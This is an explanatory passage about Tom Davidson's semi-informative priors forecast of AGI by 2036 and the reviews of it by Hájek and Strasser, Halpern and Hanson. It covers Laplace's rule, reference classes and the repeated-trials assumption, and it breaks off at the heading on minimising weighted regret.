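# Hájek and Strasser's Review of Tom Davidson's Semi-Informative Priors Report on AGI Timelines

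## Davidson's forecast and the reviews of it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson defines AGI as a computer program, or a collection of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. He estimates a probability of about 8% that someone builds AGI by the end of 2036. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Davidson worked (now called Coefficient Giving), published the report on March 25, 2021.

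Four academics reviewed Davidson's report in three documents. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser wrote one together, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the economist Robin Hanson wrote one each. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* is dated December 9, 2020, well before the report was published. Davidson added a reply to each review and linked all three reviews at the end of both the report and a shorter companion piece, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*.

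Halpern's review still contains the questionnaire that Halpern filled in. Halpern was asked to summarize the argument and to name the report's most interesting contributions, any important considerations missing from it, and any major issues to fix before publication. A second part listed some of the report's main claims so that Halpern could note any disagreement. These claims covered which inputs matter most and which matter little, whether the family of probability distributions was a good choice, and whether to average over several versions of the model. One question was whether Halpern would have preferred figures other than the report's central estimate of around 7% and range of 1 to 17%.

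The published report gives a central estimate of 8% and a range of 1 to 18%. Rounding may explain much of the gap in the central figure, since Davidson gives it as 7.5% in the final table, 7.3% in a footnote and 8.0% elsewhere, and considers any digits after the first meaningless. Still, Halpern was clearly answering questions about a draft.

### The forecaster in isolation

Davidson frames the question with a thought experiment. Suppose you went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Once a year, you learn from a message how many researchers are working on AI, how much computation they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. At the start of 2021, what should you believe about when AGI will arrive?

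Davidson also lets the forecaster use the general knowledge that a serious scientific field explicitly aims to build AGI, that most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle, that science and engineering have often reached ambitious goals, and that inventions that remake society are rare. He excludes evidence about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, and when AI researchers expect AGI. He excludes even the modest judgment that AGI cannot arrive in the next two years because present systems fall so far short.

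Davidson calls this an outside view, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for forecasting from comparable past cases rather than the details of the case at hand. He means the answer as a starting point, which readers can adjust up or down using the evidence he excluded. The probability is a degree of belief, the confidence a reasonable person would have given the information he included, rather than an objective chance like that of a radioactive atom decaying. Davidson chose 2036 because in 2016 Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, had put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years at more than 10%, and he wanted a figure to compare with that estimate.

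### Laplace's rule, and where it breaks

The mathematics starts with Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident an observer should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown probability p of a sunrise and that, before any evidence, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The observer then updates on each day's result using Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence. This gives Laplace's rule of succession, under which the next trial succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. Simply projecting the past record forward would make the observer certain of another sunrise after seeing only two, which is absurd.

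This can be applied to AGI by counting each calendar year as a trial and the arrival of AGI as a success. The years 1957 to 2020 are 64 trials, all failures. After n failures in a row, the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p under that weighting is 1/(n + 2). With n = 64, the probability of AGI in 2021 is 1/66.

If 2021 fails as well, the figure for 2022 drops to 1/67, and so on down to 1/81 for 2036. The probability that all sixteen years fail is therefore 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 65/81, or about 80%. So the probability of AGI by 2036, as Davidson works it out in the companion piece, is 1 − 65/81, about 20%. (The full report multiplies in one factor too many, a slip worth less than a percentage point.)

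The same rule gives implausibly high probabilities when applied from the start of AI research, though its 20% figure is not unreasonable. At the end of 1956, with no trials on record, it gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), an even chance of AGI in the first year of research. The chance of failure over the first ten years is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, which is 1/11, so the rule puts the probability of AGI by the end of 1966 at 91%, a figure that anyone familiar with ambitious research projects should have rejected.

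Laplace's starting assumption ignores too much relevant information. It treats "AGI arrives" and "AGI does not arrive" as symmetrical possibilities, and Davidson points out that it would yield the same forecast for building a ladder to the moon or touching a goat. The only reason for doubt it allows is the run of failures so far. But a sensible forecaster would have had another reason for doubt before any research began, because hard projects usually take a long time. Leaving that out makes the starting point in 1956 too optimistic, which makes the forecast made in 2021 too optimistic as well.

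Laplace's rule also depends on the length of a trial, which is an arbitrary choice. Switching from years to months raises the probability of AGI in the first decade from 91% to 99%, but the effect is confined to the early period. By the end of 2020 there have been 768 failed months, and the forecast for 2036 is 1 − 769/961, or 20%, the same as with yearly trials. The inflated starting probability is a more serious fault than the choice of unit, which a forecaster interested only in 2036 could accept.

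### Four inputs in place of none

Davidson's remedy is to keep Laplace's framework but make four of its implicit inputs explicit. The first-trial probability is the probability of success on the first trial, which Laplace's rule fixes at 1/2. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly the forecast moves away from that initial probability as failures accumulate. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count, usually 1956. The fourth input is the definition of a trial, which may be a year or some quantity of research effort or computation. A choice of all four inputs is an update rule. A prior is a probability held before some further evidence arrives, and Davidson calls the forecast a semi-informative prior when common sense and historical comparison guide the choice of inputs.

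"Virtual successes" are imaginary successful trials that the forecaster is assumed to have seen before the real trials begin. Laplace's rule assumes one virtual success and one virtual failure. If the first-trial probability is 1/m and there are v virtual successes, there must be v(m − 1) virtual failures, so that successes make up 1/m of the total. After n real failures, the share of successes, which is the probability that the next trial succeeds, falls to v/(vm + n), or 1/(m + n/v). Davidson usually assumes one virtual success, which makes this probability 1/(m + n).

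Davidson chooses a first-trial probability of 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, by comparing AGI with past technologies and other hard problems. With m = 300, the probability for 2021 after 64 failures is 1/364. The probability that every trial from 2021 through 2036 fails is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which equals 363/379. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%.

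The cancellation works for any m, and the answer is always 16/(m + 79). Setting m = 100 gives 8.9%, and m = 1000 gives 1.5%. Laplace's own value, m = 2, gives back the 20%. So a tenfold disagreement about how hard AGI looked in 1956 becomes roughly a sixfold disagreement about 2036. The other settings do much less, as Davidson's results for calendar-year trials show:

| First-trial probability | Standard case (one virtual success, start in 1956) | Half a virtual success | Start in 2000 |
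|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.4% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The trials could also start much earlier, because people have wanted to hand their work to machines for a very long time. If every year since 5000 BC counts as a full failed trial, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2%. Davidson thinks this is far too low for the present, because technology progressed so slowly in ancient times. When he weights each year by its technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as about 139 trials, and the estimate with m = 300 is 3.1%.

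The formula also shows how much the long wait for AGI should lower its probability. With m = 300 and no failures, the probability of AGI in a sixteen-year stretch would be 16/315, or 5.1%. Sixty-four years of failure lower it only to 4.2%, because a forecaster who initially expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. A figure near 1% must therefore come from either a belief that AGI looked extremely hard at the outset or the evidence about AI systems that the thought experiment excludes. This is one of the more useful results in the report, because "they have been trying for ages" is a common reason for doubt.

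Davidson's whole forecast assumes that research can be treated as a series of trials with a constant chance of success. He concedes that this assumption is not literally true and defends it at length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser.

### From 4% to 8%

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives a central estimate of 4%, half the headline figure. The rest comes mainly from defining trials by research effort instead. A year when the field grows quickly arguably offers more chances of success than a year when it doesn't grow. Davidson therefore counts growth of about 4% in research effort, a typical annual rate for a scientific field, as one trial. According to Davidson's preferred source, the number of AI researchers was growing at about 11% a year, so each calendar year contained between two and three trials. That raises the central estimate for 2036 to 8%. Defining trials by the computation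 used to develop the largest AI systems, which was growing even faster, raises it to 15%.

Two of Davidson's rules for computation fit poorly with the thought experiment, because they rest on estimates of the computation needed for AGI, which he lists among the evidence to leave out. One uses the computation a human brain performs in its first thirty years, and the other uses the computation evolution needed to produce the brain. The defence is that both comparisons would have seemed natural in 1956. That may be true, but the numbers come from work by Davidson's colleagues Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, which no one isolated since 1956 would have read. Together the two rules carry a quarter of the initial weight in the central forecast.

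Those weights belong to the last piece of the method, the hyperprior. Since no single update rule is clearly right, Davidson gives each an initial weight and then revises the weights according to how well each rule predicted the absence of AGI up to 2020. Take three calendar-year rules with first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, and weight them equally. The first gave only a 12% chance of 64 straight failures, the second 61% and the third 94%. Bayes' theorem shifts the weights in those proportions, to about 7%, 36% and 56%. With the weights left equal, the average forecast for 2036 would be 9.5%; with the weights revised it is 5.4%. Rules that expected early success lose most of their say. (Halpern objects to merging the rules into one probability at all.)

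The final forecasts also include some probability that AGI can never be built.

| Forecast | First-trial probability (yearly trials) | Starting weight: calendar years | Starting weight: researchers | Starting weight: computation | Starting weight: AGI impossible | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/1000 | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 1/300 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 8% | 20% |
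| High | 1/100 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 18% | 35% |

Davidson gets the low and high forecasts by moving several inputs in the same direction at once, and he considers both quite extreme. They mark the bounds of what he finds reasonable, but he doesn't state a probability that the right answer lies between them.

Davidson acknowledges that the forecast relies heavily on judgement. The weights are intuitive, the historical comparisons are loose, and other people using the same framework would reach different numbers, which they can calculate with Davidson's online tool. Davidson also warns that the probabilities for the first few years are too high because the method ignores how far AI systems fall short of AGI. To correct for this, Davidson suggests ruling out AGI up to some later date and running the calculation again. Ruling it out to the end of 2025 cuts the central estimate for 2036 from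 8.0% to 4.6%. But this correction also ignores progress. When the trials are calendar years, five years of rapid advances lower the forecast by as much as five years of stagnation, because both count as five failures.

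## Hájek and Strasser's review and the assumption of repeated trials

Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, is best known for work on the foundations of probability. He wrote the review with Jeremy Strasser, also a philosopher. They call Davidson's final probability, which was 7.3% in the draft they read, "a nice summary of his conclusion", but they object to the decimal place. They think the question and the inputs are vague, and that Davidson had to make so many arbitrary or subjective choices that a wider range would be appropriate. They add that perhaps no exact probability is justified. This fits Hájek's earlier work, since Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, lists him among the philosophers who would represent a person's confidence by a set of probability functions instead of a single one.

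None of this implies that 7.3% is too high or too low. Davidson made the same point later, when a reader described the reviews as strongly negative. He also accepts most of the criticism about subjectivity, though he thinks working through the judgement calls made his own probabilities more reasonable. The published summary drops the decimal, but its range is only one percentage point wider than in the draft Halpern reviewed, so Davidson followed the advice about the range only slightly.

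A more basic objection to the form of the model is that AI research is not a series of independent trials. Davidson's appendix on the subject refers readers to his reply to Hájek and Strasser for a longer discussion. He states the objection in his own words, and his version may differ from theirs.

### Why research is unlike tossing a coin

A Bernoulli trial is an event with two possible outcomes and a fixed chance of each, such as the toss of a coin that may be biased. Davidson's model treats every year of AI research, or every unit of research effort, as a toss of the same coin. The coin's bias is unknown but constant, and no toss affects the next.

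Researchers build on earlier results, and some results have to come before others, so research doesn't work like a series of repeated trials. If AGI requires computers far faster than those of the 1950s, then the chance of building it in 1957 was zero, and the model is wrong to count that year's failure as evidence about how hard the job would be in 2021. The model also has trouble representing progress, because the probability it gives to success on the next trial can only fall as the years go by, even in a field that is getting closer to its goal, where it should rise.

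Suppose, as an invented example, that a project has three steps that researchers must complete in order, and that each year they have a 5% chance of completing the step they are on. They can't finish in the first two years, and their chance of finishing in the third is 1 in 8,000. An observer who knows only that they haven't finished by the start of the tenth year should give them a 0.3% chance of finishing that year. If they still haven't finished by the start of the sixtieth, the chance for that year is 2.7%. A forecaster who assumed repeated trials would have started with too high an estimate and lowered it after each failure, while the true chance was rising.

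### Three ways to answer it

Davidson's simplest answer is to start the count later. If success was impossible before some date, the forecaster can ignore the failures before it. One of Davidson's rules for computation does this by assuming that nobody could have built AGI before developers had used, on a single system, about as much computation as a human brain performs in a few weeks or months, a threshold they crossed only recently. A later start deals well with the years when AGI was out of reach, but it doesn't help with gradual progress after that, because the chance of success stays constant from the new start-time onward.

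Davidson also built multi-step models. In the conjunctive model, researchers must achieve several goals, each with its own semi-informative prior. In the sequential model, they must achieve the goals one after another. Both models make AGI much less likely in the early decades, as they should. To compare the sequential model with the simple one, he chose inputs that gave both the same probability of AGI within a hundred years. After about fifty years, the sequential model gives a higher probability of success on the next trial, but the two probabilities stay within a factor of 2 of each other.

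This is because the sequential model contains no information about how many steps remain. For all the forecaster knows, there may be only one. In the sixtieth year of the invented project, there is a 54% chance that only the last step is left, and 54% of 5% is the 2.7% given above. An observer who knew how many steps were left would put the chance of finishing that year at 5% if only the last remained and at zero if two did. So the agreement between Davidson's models depends on the forecaster not looking at the state of the field. Davidson himself says the conclusion is plausible only for someone who remains agnostic about how far away AGI is.

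That is fair within the thought experiment, which excludes such evidence. But a factor of 2 matters here, because it is the difference between his 4% estimate from calendar years and his 8% headline figure. He also tested only a few kinds of sequential model, so others might differ by more.

Davidson's most ambitious answer is that the trials don't have to be real. Each update rule implies a probability distribution, called a beta-geometric distribution, over the total effort needed to build AGI, whether effort is measured in time, research or computation. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI has still not arrived after n trials is (m − 1)/(m − 1 + n). A forecaster could start from this curve. If m is 300 and each trial is a year of ordinary effort, AGI will take more than 299 years with probability one half and more than 598 years with probability one third. Someone who finds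 those odds sensible can use the forecast without believing that AGI development consists of repeated trials.

It then matters whether this family of curves is broad enough. Halpern asked how anyone could tell whether a set of distributions was "adequate", and Davidson replied that a different set with similarly chosen parameters would not change the results by more than a factor of 2.

### Testing the claim about the curve

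Davidson compares several distributions in Appendix 12 of his report. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the standard rule with one virtual success gives an 8.9% probability of AGI by 2036, while a geometric distribution gives 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The geometric distribution describes a forecaster who is certain that the chance is 1 in 100 on every trial and so learns nothing from failure. The two results differ by a factor of about 1.7, which is within Davidson's limit. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the results are 4.2% and 5.2%, and at 1/1000 they are almost the same.

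The first-trial probability has a much larger effect, since changing it tenfold changes the forecast about sixfold. This supports Davidson's view that his results depend more on the inputs than on the shape of the distribution.

However, the comparison leaves out the case that the objection is about, in which the chance of success rises over time. In a geometric distribution the chance stays constant, and in Davidson's own family the forecaster's estimate of it falls. A forecaster might instead have believed in 1956 that AGI was equally likely to arrive in any of the next 200 years. Given no success so far, the chance for the coming year would rise from 1/200 in 1957 to 1/136 in 2021, and the probability of AGI between 2021 and 2036 would be 16/136, or about 12%. Davidson's rule with m = 100, which also gives a 50% chance of AGI after about a century, gives 8.9% for the same period. In this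 case, a steadily rising chance makes some difference, but less than switching from calendar years to research effort. A forecaster who expected AGI to arrive in a narrow band of years could get a very different answer. Davidson accepts that the argument in Appendix 12 is not conclusive.

Treating the curve as basic also helps with a complaint about the term "first trial". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's 2022 illustrated guide to the framework, argued that the first trial is not clear-cut, has no sensible probability, and certainly has no bearing on the success of all later trials. The commenter called the resulting prior "useless". Someone replied by asking whether the real problem was the use of trials or the constant chance of success, and noted that forecasters commonly apply Laplace's rule to events that have never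 happened. They were more sympathetic to the complaint about the constant chance, but pointed out that Davidson relaxes that assumption in his extended models.

The commenter is right that no event in 1957 deserves to be called the first trial. But 1/300 also means that AGI has about an even chance of taking more than 300 years of ordinary research, and people can debate that claim without identifying a first trial. This doesn't answer the other half of the complaint. Someone who thinks the difficulty of AGI in 1957 is no evidence of its difficulty in 2021 has no reason to accept a curve in which one number determines the values for both dates.

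### Choosing what to count

If the trials are only a device, their length should not affect the answer. Under Laplace's rule it does, at least in the early years. Switching from yearly to monthly trials raises the probability of AGI in the first year of research from 50% to 92%. Davidson corrects for this by lowering the first-trial probability whenever he shortens the trial. A first-trial probability of 1/3589 for monthly trials exactly matches 1/300 for yearly ones, and the forecast for 2036 is then 192/4548, the same 4.2% as before. His actual calculations use tiny trials, such as a 0.01% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done.

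When Davidson counts research effort instead of years, he takes his figure of 4% growth per trial from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the number of US researchers grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Defining trials by percentage growth builds in diminishing returns, since going from 1,000 years of accumulated work to 2,000 adds as many trials as going from 100 to 200.

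This partly answers the objection about constant chances, because the annual chance of AGI now varies with the growth of the field. But it also makes the forecast depend on a quantity that is hard to measure. Estimates of growth in the number of AI researchers in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21% a year. His preferred figure of 11% comes from the 2019 AI Index, which counted peer-reviewed papers, and the number of papers can grow faster than the number of researchers. With m = 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 would be about 3% if the field had grown by 3% a year since 1956, and about 12% if it had grown by 21% a year.

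For computation, one trial is a 20% increase in the amount used to develop the largest AI systems. Davidson bases this on an OpenAI analysis, which found that developers could match the performance of a seven-year-old image classifier with 44 times less computation. If the total years of research doubled over that period, one doubling of research was worth about five and a half doublings of computation. Davidson rounds this to a rule that 1% more research is worth 5% more computation, so 4% more research is worth 20% more computation. He calls the argument merely suggestive, which seems right because the exchange rate comes from one task.

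Computation trials give the higher central estimate of 15% partly because of the unit of measurement, but also because that estimate gives half its weight to a late start-time.

### The count at the end of 2026

If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures under the calendar-year rule. With m = 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is then 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. This is almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen. The probability for the next year alone falls only from 1/364 to 1/370, and the probability over the sixteen years to the end of 2042 is still 4.2%.

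Counting trials by computation gives a very different result. If the computation behind the largest systems grows fourfold in a year, that year contains about 7.6 trials, because 1.2 to the power of 7.6 is about 4. Six such years add about 46 failures to the record, which lowers the chance of AGI on each later trial. But the later trials also come faster, and ten more years of fourfold annual growth would bring another 76. The rule with m = 300 gives a 16% probability of AGI within those ten years if there are 100 failures on record at the start, and 11% if there are 300.

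Those figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Fourfold growth for ten years multiplies computation about a million times. Davidson assumes that the price of computation will fall a hundredfold by 2036, and at that pace it would fall about eighteenfold in ten years. Spending would therefore have to grow nearly 60,000-fold, from $100 million on one system to about $6 trillion.

Davidson's far more modest central case assumes that spending on the largest system rises to $1 billion by 2036 and then stays there. He called this conservative because the economic value of AGI would give companies a strong reason to spend more, and his high case allows $100 billion. If developers pass $1 billion well before 2036, his central case counts too few trials. At a given price of computation, every tenfold increase in spending adds 12.6 trials, so even a hundredfold increase from $1 billion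 to $100 billion adds only 25. With m = 300 and 300 failures so far, 25 extra trials raise the forecast by at most four percentage points.

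## Can reference classes fix the starting probability?

The forecast depends most on the first-trial probability, whatever the forecaster counts as a trial. Davidson tested this by starting from Laplace's rule and varying one input at a time. Start-times between 1800 and 2000 gave a 7% to 43% probability of AGI by 2036, and different definitions of a trial gave 14% to 71%. Cutting the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/10,000 lowered the forecast from 20% to less than 0.2%. He warns readers not to trust these particular figures, because most of them keep Laplace's inflated starting value, but only the first-trial probability could make AGI by 2036 look very unlikely.

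Davidson estimates the starting probability by comparing AGI with four groups of other cases, or reference classes. He calls these comparisons merely suggestive and says much more empirical work could be done. He finds this "somewhat unfortunate" given how much depends on them.

### Davidson's four classes

Davidson gives the most weight to highly ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious STEM field is trying to develop. Such fields have often reached ambitious goals within a few decades. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, yet they had built an atomic bomb by 1945. Nobody had managed sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine before 1900, yet people landed on the moon in 1969. Based on this record, Davidson would give AGI between a 5% and a 50% chance of arriving in the first 50 years of research.

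If the first-trial probability is 1/m, the chance of success in the first 50 years is 50/(m + 49). That is 5% when m is 951 and 50% when m is 51, which is why Davidson sets a floor of 1/1000 and a ceiling of 1/50. His eventual choice of 1/300 implies a 14% chance in the first 50 years.

The 5% is an informed intuition rather than a measured frequency. Davidson admits that his list of examples is biased towards successes. A fair count would include goals like commercial fusion power, which physicists have pursued since the 1950s. The start dates are also odd, since nobody was trying to build an atomic bomb in 1930, while people had been trying to fly for centuries before 1900.

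The second class consists of technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counts two in the past 10,000 years: the Neolithic Revolution, which brought farming, and the Industrial Revolution. AGI would be one of several possible transformative technologies, so its chance of arriving in a given year can't exceed the chance that at least one of them arrives. Two cases in 10,000 years would cap AGI's annual chance at 1/5000 and its probability of arriving by 2036 at 0.3%.

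Davidson gets a ceiling fifty times higher by assuming that a transformative technology is twice as likely in a year when technology improves by 2% as in a year when it improves by 1%. He estimates that all the technological progress in human history amounts to 80 to 260 years of progress at the 1957 pace. Two revolutions in that span come to one every 40 to 130 years, and he settles on a ceiling of 1/100. The assumption is reasonable, but two events are far too few to test it. If only the Industrial Revolution counts, the ceiling halves. Davidson gives this class only a little weight because it has so few members.

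The third class, other exciting technologies that STEM fields are now pursuing, is a check on the first. If being the goal of a serious field gives AGI a decent probability, it must give other such goals one too, and Davidson doesn't want to predict many more breakthroughs than recent decades have produced. A reader commenting on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his post, suggested candidates including mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age.

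If there are ten such goals, each with a first-trial probability of 1/300, a forecaster should expect 1.4 successes in the first 50 years. The expected number rises to 3.4 with a probability of 1/100 and to about five with 1/50. Davidson again sets the ceiling at about 1/100, but a longer list of goals would call for a lower one. He gives this reference class little weight because the argument needs several assumptions he considers problematic.

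The last class is notable mathematical conjectures, which would be a good comparison if AGI requires one deep insight, such as a new algorithm. Davidson uses an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, to get a 6% probability of AGI by 2036 and 25% by 2100. Under his formula, these figures imply a first-trial probability of about 1/180. He trusts this class least because he doubts that resolving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. Halpern thought the data were more relevant than Davidson did.

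| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious STEM field | at least 1/1000 | at least 1% | most |
| Transformative technologies | at most 1/100 | at most 9% | some |
| Other STEM goals now pursued | at most 1/100 | at most 9% | little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/180 | 6% | least |

This is where Davidson's range of 1/1000 to 1/100 comes from, but no calculation from the weights produces his choice of 1/300. A floor and a ceiling can't be averaged like two estimates, and the only estimate in the table is higher than 1/300. The case for 1/300 is that it is near the middle of the range, about three times the bottom and a third of the top. The top of the range comes from classes he trusts less than the first. The STEM class alone would allow 1/50, which gives a 12% probability of AGI by 2036.

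He gives another reason for avoiding high values in a footnote to the copy of the report on the old Open Philanthropy website. A forecaster who starts with a high first-trial probability and some suspicion that AGI is impossible will treat the failures so far as strong evidence of impossibility. If the initial probability of impossibility is 10%, 64 failed years raise it to 47% when the first-trial probability is 1/10, but only to 15% when it is 1/100.

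### Hájek's reference class problem

Hájek had written about the trouble with such comparisons long before he reviewed Davidson's work. His 2007 paper *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* is about probability in general. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which class is used. An insurer estimating the chance that a particular 60-year-old woman will live to 80 could look up the figures for women, smokers, marathon runners or people whose parents lived past 90. She may belong to all of these groups, and each could give a different answer.

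Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often an outcome occurs within a class. Hájek argues that versions of the rival theories have it too. Laplace's classical theory divides the possibilities into equally likely cases, and the probability depends on how they are divided. The propensity theory identifies probability with the tendency of a kind of set-up to produce an outcome, and people can describe the same set-up in different ways.

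Davidson treats probability as a degree of belief. Someone who takes that view can avoid the reference class problem by requiring only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, but then it would be acceptable to be 99% confident of AGI next year, or to put the chance at one in a billion. Hájek objects that such a theory does not explain why probability should guide reasoning or actions. A theory that ties beliefs to past frequencies, as Davidson's method does, offers guidance but still faces the reference class problem.

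Hájek responds by treating conditional probability as basic. The woman then has one probability of reaching 80 given that she smokes and another given that she runs marathons. These probabilities don't conflict, because neither is meant to be her unconditional probability of reaching 80. He says this dissolves what he calls the metaphysical problem, but concedes that an epistemological one remains, since anyone forming a belief or making a decision must still choose which conditional probability to use.

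This partly helps Davidson. He could say without contradicting himself that the first-trial probability is at least 1/1000 given only that AGI is the goal of a STEM field, and about 1/180 given only that it resembles a mathematical conjecture. But his forecaster knows that AGI fits several of these descriptions. The forecaster therefore needs the probability given all of them, and there may be no past case that fits them all. As the forecaster adds relevant details, the reference class shrinks until AGI is its only member.

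In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) similarly argue that statistical tools can't solve the reference class problem for an individual probability, which is what Davidson needs, though they can keep the problem small when someone is making many predictions at once.

### The reviewers' suggestions

In their review, which is separate from the 2007 paper, Hájek and Strasser complain about vague inputs and subjective choices, and this complaint applies to the reference classes too. Davidson concedes in a footnote that he defines the classes with vague words like "ambitious" and "serious". He thanks Hájek and Strasser for "making the link with reference classes" in another footnote, in a part of the report about how far a run of failures should move a forecast. Neither the complaint nor the thanks implies that they wanted him to abandon the four classes.

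Davidson also lists alternative classes that unnamed reviewers suggested. One is "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Others are hard business problems and the time between a technology's conception and its realisation. Someone also proposed identifying AGI with the automation of 90% of today's jobs, or with some milestone in the size of the world economy. Davidson says he isn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would give.

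The time from conception to realisation is fairly easy to convert into a first-trial probability, because a typical wait of N years corresponds to a probability of about 1/N. The suggested examples are computers, from Babbage to Turing, and flight, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Charles Babbage designed his Analytical Engine in the 1830s and Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936. That wait of about 100 years gives a first-trial probability of 1/100 and an 8.9% probability of AGI by 2036. Flight took about 2,300 years, counting from around 400 BC, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/2300 and a 0.7% probability of AGI by 2036.

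So the first example matches Davidson's upper bound and the second falls well below his lower bound. Davidson also uses flight as an example of how quickly STEM research can move. It took a few years or two millennia, depending on when one starts counting. A forecaster who counts from antiquity for flight should arguably do the same for AGI, since the ancient Greeks told stories about artificial servants. Adding 2,400 years of failure to a first-trial probability of 1/2300 lowers the forecast for 2036 to about 0.3%. However, this class makes AGI look too easy in one respect, because it contains only technologies that somebody eventually built.

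The ancient ambitions do include failures, since people have achieved only one of the six, flying to the moon. If all six date from 5000 BC, that is one success in about 42,000 years of trying, far below 1/3000, the lowest value Davidson thinks anyone could easily defend. But Davidson weights years by technological progress, which reduces the 42,000 years to the equivalent of roughly 1,200, and 1/1200 is close to his lowest value. The same class can therefore support an extreme forecast or a fairly ordinary one, depending on how the forecaster counts the years.

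### Is a rough comparison better than none?

Davidson thinks that making the best use of a few reference classes is better than using none, and he has a good argument for it. Laplace's rule uses none, and it roughly predicts that whatever has lasted this long will last about as long again. Someone who applied it to a month-old building would expect the building to stand for about another month. People expect it to stand much longer because they know how long buildings usually last. A forecaster who uses no reference classes for AGI still needs a first-trial probability, and Laplace's 1/2 is much worse than anything in Davidson's range.

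Davidson also chose some classes that suggest high probabilities and others that suggest low ones, so that the result wouldn't depend on one class, and this does limit the effect of a bad comparison. A reader who thinks the Neolithic Revolution is irrelevant to software can drop the second class and see how the result changes. Davidson is also open about how subjective the weights are.

But a forecaster who uses four classes still faces the choice that Hájek described, because they have to decide which classes to include, how to define each one and how much to trust it. Someone who gave most weight to ancient ambitions, counted Davidson's way, could put the probability of AGI by 2036 at a little over 1% without making a mathematical mistake.

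Davidson judges how much weight a class deserves by asking whether AGI is a typical member, whether the argument from the class to a number is convincing, and whether the members are likely to be about equally hard to develop. The class of ancient ambitions does badly on these criteria because immortality and a trip to the moon are hardly comparable problems, and because experts agree that AGI is possible, while there is no such agreement about teleportation. The STEM class does better on feasibility, but it also mixes projects of very different difficulty, from antibiotics to the moon landing. The criteria give a reason to prefer one class to another, but they help much less in choosing between 1/300 and 1/1000, a choice that changes the forecast for 2036 almost threefold.

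## Halpern's and Hanson's reviews, and the use of a single probability

Joseph Halpern had no quarrel with the size of Davidson's number. He thought 7% was about as reasonable as any other single estimate, and that the report was the most serious attempt he had seen to work out when AGI will arrive. But he wouldn't have bet money on the conclusions, and he objected to the aim of producing a single estimate. (The review carries no name, but its author's preferred decision rule comes from a 2015 paper by Halpern and Samantha Leung, and Davidson thanks Halpern for reviewing the full report.)

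Halpern compares a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is unknown. People give heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases, in the second because they have no reason to favour either side. The probability alone doesn't show that they know much more about the first coin than the second.

Davidson's model does keep track of it. After ten heads in a row, the first person still says 1/2, while under Laplace's rule the second says 11/12. The number of virtual successes controls how much the probability moves in response to evidence. A forecaster who reports only 8% leaves this information out, so the reader can't tell how firmly to hold that figure. A range helps, but Halpern complained that Davidson hadn't said how confident he was in the range.

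### Considerations nobody has thought of

Halpern couldn't name an obvious factor that Davidson had missed, but he suspected that Davidson had kept finding new ones as he worked, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computation. Halpern guessed that ten smart people would find more.

Halpern could also imagine events that would change the chance of success from one year to the next. A government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, a forecaster should recalculate after each one. Although Davidson had built a sequential model, Halpern thought such changes deserved far more attention than they got.

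He also found it strange to assume that the number of AI researchers grows at a constant rate, because there would eventually be more AI researchers than people. At 11% a year, the field would grow about 34,000-fold in a century. The published forecast uses 11% only until 2036 and 4.3% after that, which still multiplies the field almost eightyfold between 2020 and 2100.

Davidson agreed that he had probably left things out, and said readers should treat the results as one perspective on AGI timelines, not a comprehensive analysis. Unknown factors are a reason for a wider range, but they don't show whether the central estimate of 8% is too high or too low. A hostile government would delay AGI, for example, while a race between countries might bring it forward.

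### Minimising weighted regret

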